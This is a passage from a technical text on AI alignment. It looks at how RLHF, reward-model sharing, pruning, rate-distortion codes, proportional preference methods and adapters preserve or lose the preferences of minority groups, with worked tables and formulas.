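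The experiments used simulated groups whose membership was known. In the film review task, the majority wanted short reviews, while the minority wanted positive reviews and, to a lesser extent, short ones. In the mathematics task, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones. The table shows the minority's average score. A model trained with the true preferences reached 0.808 on film reviews and 0.415 on mathematics.

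| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews, MaxMin | Film reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

The shared layer helped most where the minority was smallest. On mathematics, separate reward models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, which fits the idea that a group needs other groups' data only while its own are scarce. On film reviews with a 1% minority, the shared layer also raised the majority's score, from 0.445 to 0.693. In a smaller experiment on dialogue, also with a 1% minority, the majority's score fell from −0.12 to −0.33, while the minority's rose only from −0.04 to 0.02.

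The paper also derives an error bound for each group that shrinks as the whole dataset grows, even if the group's part of it doesn't. The bound can't hold in general, because it would give the same guarantee to a group that had contributed no comparisons. The network can learn what brevity is from other people's choices, but it can learn how much the group cares about brevity only from the group's own choices.

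So the method suits a minority that weighs familiar traits in an unusual way. It helps less when a minority values a trait that nobody else does, because the majority's data then contain little information about that trait. The shared layer can also become a bottleneck. With two groups and $K = 2$, each group could have its own column, but with fifty groups and sixteen columns, the layer would have to leave something out, and the best fit to the pooled data would probably omit what matters to the fewest people.

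### Limiting what each group loses to pruning

Reweighting can also protect groups when a developer shrinks a finished model. Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, compare each group's loss of accuracy from pruning with the overall loss. If $\Delta_g$ is the accuracy that group $g$ loses and $\Delta$ is the accuracy lost on the whole dataset, they require

$$\Delta_g - \Delta \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every group}$$

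With a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 3 percentage points, for example, no group may lose more than 5 points if overall accuracy falls by 2.

The algorithm sets each group's weight automatically, using a multiplier that starts at zero, rises while the group is over its limit and falls when it is under. A larger multiplier makes the group's errors count more as the pruned network retrains. A batch of training examples may contain very few from a small group, so the algorithm estimates each group's accuracy from its most recent examples across many batches.

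One test used a network that classified photographs of faces by race, with a separate limit for each combination of race and gender. These are the results with 92.5% of the weights removed.

| | Overall accuracy, training photos | Worst group's extra loss, training photos | Overall accuracy, new photos | Worst group's extra loss, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 95.1% | 30.7 points | 79.2% | 3.6 points |
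| Retraining with limits | 93.4% | 2.3 points | 79.5% | 3.3 points |

On the training photos, the limits nearly eliminated a large disparity and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points. The heavily pruned network therefore had enough capacity to fit the small groups' photos, but ordinary retraining had used that capacity for something else. This is good evidence that a loss after pruning can come from how a network uses its capacity rather than from how much it has.

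The two networks were indistinguishable on new photos. Hashemizadeh and colleagues report that every method they tested, including their own, failed to reduce the disparities on unseen data. The network may have memorized the extra photos instead of learning what they had in common, in which case the problem would be too few examples. The photos show real people, but the groups are demographic labels and the task involves no values. Applying the method to values would require enough labeled examples of each protected value for the protection to carry over to new prompts.

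### Requiring the output to match the population

An ordinary code that drops spoiler warnings assigns every reader the average preference about them, which erases the real differences between readers. A developer could prevent this by requiring the rebuilt preferences to vary as much as the real ones. Qian and colleagues found that this requirement gives every component a rate above zero, as long as the limit on error is also binding.

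The reason is that the first bits become much more valuable. Suppose the rebuilt preference has the same variance $\sigma^2$ as the real one and a correlation of $\rho$ with it. Then

$$\text{error} = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho), \qquad \text{rate} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2)$$

A correlation of 0.1 takes only 0.007 bits and lowers the error by 10%, whereas an ordinary code would lower it by 1% with the same number of bits. At very small rates, the reduction in error grows with the square root of the number of bits, so it is always worth giving a component a little capacity, however weak it is.

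Qian and colleagues assume, however, that the encoder and decoder share an unlimited supply of random numbers. The decoder has to add random variation to make the rebuilt readers differ. If the encoder has access to that variation in advance, it can pick the message that gives the result closest to the truth.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Vector Gaussian Sources with Limited Common Randomness*, worked out what happens when this supply is limited. The cutoff comes back. For a perfect match, with $R$ bits of capacity and $C$ bits of shared randomness, the cutoff $\theta$ is the solution of

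$$\sum_i \max\left(0, \log_2\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\theta}\right) = 2R + C$$

The table applies their formulas to the film site.

| 4 bits per reader | Sentiment | Formality | Humor | Spoiler warnings | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No matching requirement | 2 bits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Perfect match, unlimited shared randomness | 1.90 bits | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Perfect match, no shared randomness | 2 bits | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 3.50 |

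Without shared randomness, the code divides its bits exactly as ordinary reverse water-filling does, and the total error doubles. Spoiler warnings get bits only if the encoder and decoder share more than 3 bits of randomness per reader.

In the last row, the recorded opinions about spoilers have the right spread, but the decoder generates them at random. A reader who hates spoilers is as likely as anyone else to be recorded as not minding them. The error on this preference is 0.5, compared with 0.25 if every reader were assigned the average. The larger error affects all readers, including those the requirement was meant to help.

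It isn't clear what would serve as shared randomness in a trained model. When a language model samples an answer, it uses random numbers that had no influence on its training. That resembles the row with no shared randomness, so the result of Qian and colleagues is weak grounds for expecting a matching requirement to stop a network from dropping values. The theory also shows again that total error reveals little. Wang and colleagues prove that a code that divides its bits by ordinary reverse water-filling, and only then adjusts its output to match the population, has at most about a third more error than the best code.

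### Answers in proportion to preferences

Two changes to RLHF pursue the same aim with language models. Standard RLHF turns a majority into a near-certainty and favors whatever the reference model already produced. Preference matching, which Xiao and colleagues propose, replaces the penalty for drifting from the reference model with a penalty of $\log\pi(y)$, so that the language model maximizes

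$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(y) - \log\pi(y)\right]$$

On average the new term equals the entropy of the answers, so it rewards variety. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula again. If the reward model has recorded an 80/20 split between two answers, the policy produces them in an 80/20 ratio.

This objective would also reward gibberish if it were applied to every possible text, because meaningless strings vastly outnumber sensible ones. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the new penalty only to responses to which the reference model assigns a reasonably high probability, and keep the old penalty for the rest.

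The setting that reduced Llama-2-7B's mismatch with the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 also lengthened its average answer from 108 to 254 tokens. Perplexity, which Xiao and colleagues use as a measure of fluency, worsened from 4.82 to 5.64. A longer text has more ways to vary, so a model can probably earn some of the reward for variety just by writing more, which gives everyone who uses it more to read.

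Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, keeps the reference model but separates two things that the usual penalty ties together. One weight, $\alpha$, rewards variety, and another, $\beta$, rewards staying close to what the reference model would say. For two responses, with $p$ the share of people who prefer response $y$, the best policy is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,p^{1/\alpha}$$

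Standard RLHF is the case $\alpha = \beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and a small $\beta$, the policy roughly matches the population's preferences. In the earlier example, four in five people preferred response A, but the reference model produced B 99 times as often, and standard RLHF with $\beta = 1$ produced A only 4% of the time. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, A would appear 72% of the time.

In practice, quality fell as variety rose, perhaps partly because of noisy labels, so Slocum and colleagues got the best results with a setting between the standard one and full proportionality. Their main tests measured the variety of chat responses, success at mathematics over repeated attempts, and how well the models' confidence matched their accuracy. Soft preference learning beat standard DPO by 10% on the hardest grade-school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts at each, but standard DPO did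 best on easy and medium problems.

The preference-matching experiments and the chat tests of soft preference learning used real human comparisons, while the models in the other two tests learned from an AI's preferences. None of these experiments tracked an identified minority. Preference matching also aims to reproduce the split in the reward model, which may differ from the split in the population. If the reward model has dropped the preference for short reviews, it scores short and long reviews the same, and a perfectly matched policy is equally likely to write either.

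A proportional policy can even hurt a minority whose wishes conflict with nobody else's. In the film review example, standard RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$ would produce the shorter of two otherwise equal reviews 96% of the time, which suits the minority and leaves the majority no worse off. The proportional policy would produce it 58% of the time.

When people's wishes do conflict, a model can give each kind of reply at the right frequency and still give many people the wrong one. Suppose one bereaved person in five wants a religious reply. If a model gives religious replies to a random fifth of them, the frequency matches, but only 4% of all the bereaved people want a religious reply and get one. Another 16% want one and don't get it, and 16% get one they don't want. To do better, the model has to recognize who wants which reply, and storing the information it needs for that takes capacity.

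### Changing the training data

Gu, Lyu and colleagues, who found the thresholds in the recall of invented biographies, also proposed two ways for a model to learn more from the same share of training text. Both methods make each remaining fact appear more often, and they improved recall.

One way is to discard some of the biographies at random. Halving the number of biographies in the 20% mixture doubles how often each remaining one appears. By the knapsack account, that should help about as much as raising the biographies' share to a third. At shares of 30% and 35%, the 70-million-parameter model recalled 7% and 27% of the facts. If it recalled a fifth of the facts left after halving, it would know about a tenth of the original ones, compared with 0.4% when trained on all of them.

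For rarely stated norms, this means that people decide which ones to drop before training. Suppose a developer has a hundred rare norms, all below the threshold. Training on the fifty most important might teach the model those fifty, while training on all hundred would teach it almost none. The loss would fall entirely on people who care about the other fifty. Still, people can select norms by how much they matter, whereas compression favors those with the strongest signal.

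The other strategy is compact rephrasing, which restates facts in fewer words so that each appears more often in the same amount of text. Norms can be rephrased this way too. A conversation in which an assistant declines to reveal someone's illness to an employer may take several hundred words, but the rule behind it takes about ten, so the same amount of text could state the rule dozens of times.

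But a model that can recite a rule doesn't necessarily follow it. The long conversation also shows what a request for private information looks like and how to refuse it politely, which a one-line rule leaves out. People who agree about the conversation may also disagree about how to word the rule. Gu, Lyu and colleagues tested their strategies on facts about people, which lose very little when stated briefly. It is unknown whether the gains would carry over to norms.

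Neither strategy helps when the responses being compared don't differ on the norm. Zhang, Milli and colleagues used a single prompt to generate diverse candidates that differ on it, which strengthens the signal without changing the model or the loss. But this uses annotators' time, because each comparison chosen to reveal religious preferences leaves time for one fewer about accuracy or tone.

### Reserving capacity

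A developer can also reserve some capacity for a weak value. Suppose the film site reserves half a bit for spoiler warnings and divides the other 3.5 bits by reverse water-filling. It then retains 50% of the variance in spoiler warnings, 92% in sentiment, 84% in formality and 37% in humor, with a total error of 2.01. The result is similar to giving spoiler warnings a higher weight, but their capacity no longer depends on how strong the other preferences are.

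*CuMA* (2026) similarly handles cultural differences by giving a language model several adapters (small sets of added weights) and using demographic information to decide which of them handle a prompt. Training on one culture's answers then interferes less with what the model has learned from another's. Its tests use survey answers and preferences from real people, unlike the experiments with MaxMin-RLHF and the shared layer.

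Adapters do add some capacity. A rank-8 LoRA adapter for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has 65,536 weights, or 0.4% of the matrix, so ten of them add 4%. If the total has to stay fixed, each additional culture leaves less capacity for the others. An adapter for a whole country can also drop the values of a minority there, for the same reasons that a single model for the whole world can.

Separate adapters are useful only if the developer knows whose preferences each label reflects. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), a mainly theoretical paper, examines how much of this information is necessary. If a single policy has to serve several types of people, the best target is the average of their rewards, and anonymous comparisons don't contain enough information to find it. Even a little information about the annotators brings a real improvement. If every type gives feedback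 on the same comparison, a method that trains the language model directly can in principle learn the best policy, but the paper proves that no such method can do this while using the data efficiently.

Averaging rewards, unlike averaging choices, accounts for how much each outcome matters to each person. In the Pell Grant example, averaging choices favors leaving the information out, but averaging rewards could favor including it because the students who need it lose so much without it.

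Much of the burden of collecting this information falls on annotators, who have to judge more items and may have to disclose their religion, income or politics. The clustering step of MaxMin-RLHF requires linking each person's choices under an anonymous number, which reveals less but takes enough choices from each person to tell the groups apart. A system that routes by culture needs the same kind of personal information from its users. Users who withhold it, or whose views are unusual for their background, may get an adapter trained on other people's values.
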